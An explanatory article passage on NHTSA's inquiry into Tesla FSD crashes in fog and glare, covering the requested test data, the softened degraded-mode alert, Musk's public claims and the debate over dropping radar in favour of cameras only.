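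- the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in fog, smoke and glare
- the conditions that the system cannot recognise.

The agency also asks what Tesla gave up when it reduced false alarms and the braking they caused. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and the agency wants to know why and to see any safety tests. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers are also more likely to miss a real warning.

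The inquiry also covers Tesla's public statements. In its letter, the agency quotes Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" and a company post that it can drive in "whiteout conditions", and asks whether these match what the system can do. Such claims matter almost as much as the alerts because the system depends on its driver, and a driver who believes them has less reason to watch the road in fog.

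Tesla's answers to NHTSA were due on 12 August. On 6 August the agency extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 answers, including those on individual crashes, alerts and false alarms (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

### Are cameras enough?

Tesla's case for using only cameras is partly about cost and partly technical. WJR describes the company as betting that cheaper cars will make large robotaxi fleets affordable. Musk is said to believe that conflicting data from several kinds of sensors confuse the system, and that this is riskier than relying on one kind. He reportedly also dropped a high-resolution radar that Tesla had developed because it added more noise than useful signal. Both claims about Musk come from 试驾备忘录 (2026), in *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, an AI-generated article on the Chinese site Sina, so the details may be wrong.

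In April 2025 Tesla also announced "direct photon counting", software that it said eliminates the cameras' loss of performance in glare. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind this claim. Better processing of the raw signal could well help with glare, if the sensor still records some contrast. It could do much less in dense fog, where little of an object's light reaches the lens.

Simple fusion can do worse in dense fog than a camera alone, so the worry about conflicting sensors has some basis. But fusion that gave less weight to uninformative data did better than the camera, which is a reason to combine sensors carefully, not necessarily to remove them. A car with only cameras also can't compare different kinds of sensor. Comparing its cameras with one another can reveal a dirty lens, but fog affects all of them.

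Critics connect the crashes to Tesla's removal of radar. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) says NHTSA is now examining that decision. "Radar Saves Us" is the title of an internal document that Tesla gave to the agency. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and has asked for the related messages and test records. The title alone doesn't show what Tesla's engineers found.

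The physics supports the critics on the crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead. Radar detects vehicles well, and fog hardly weakens its signal. It is unknown whether radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes, because the braking software would also have had to act on the radar when it disagreed with the cameras.

Lambert, who also writes for Electrek, argues that LiDAR and radar would solve the problem with pets at night. This is convincing for LiDAR, which supplies its own light, but less so for radar, which has trouble detecting even pedestrians. LiDAR would help little in dense fog, where the LiDAR-only detector in Seeing Through Fog did far worse than the camera-only one.
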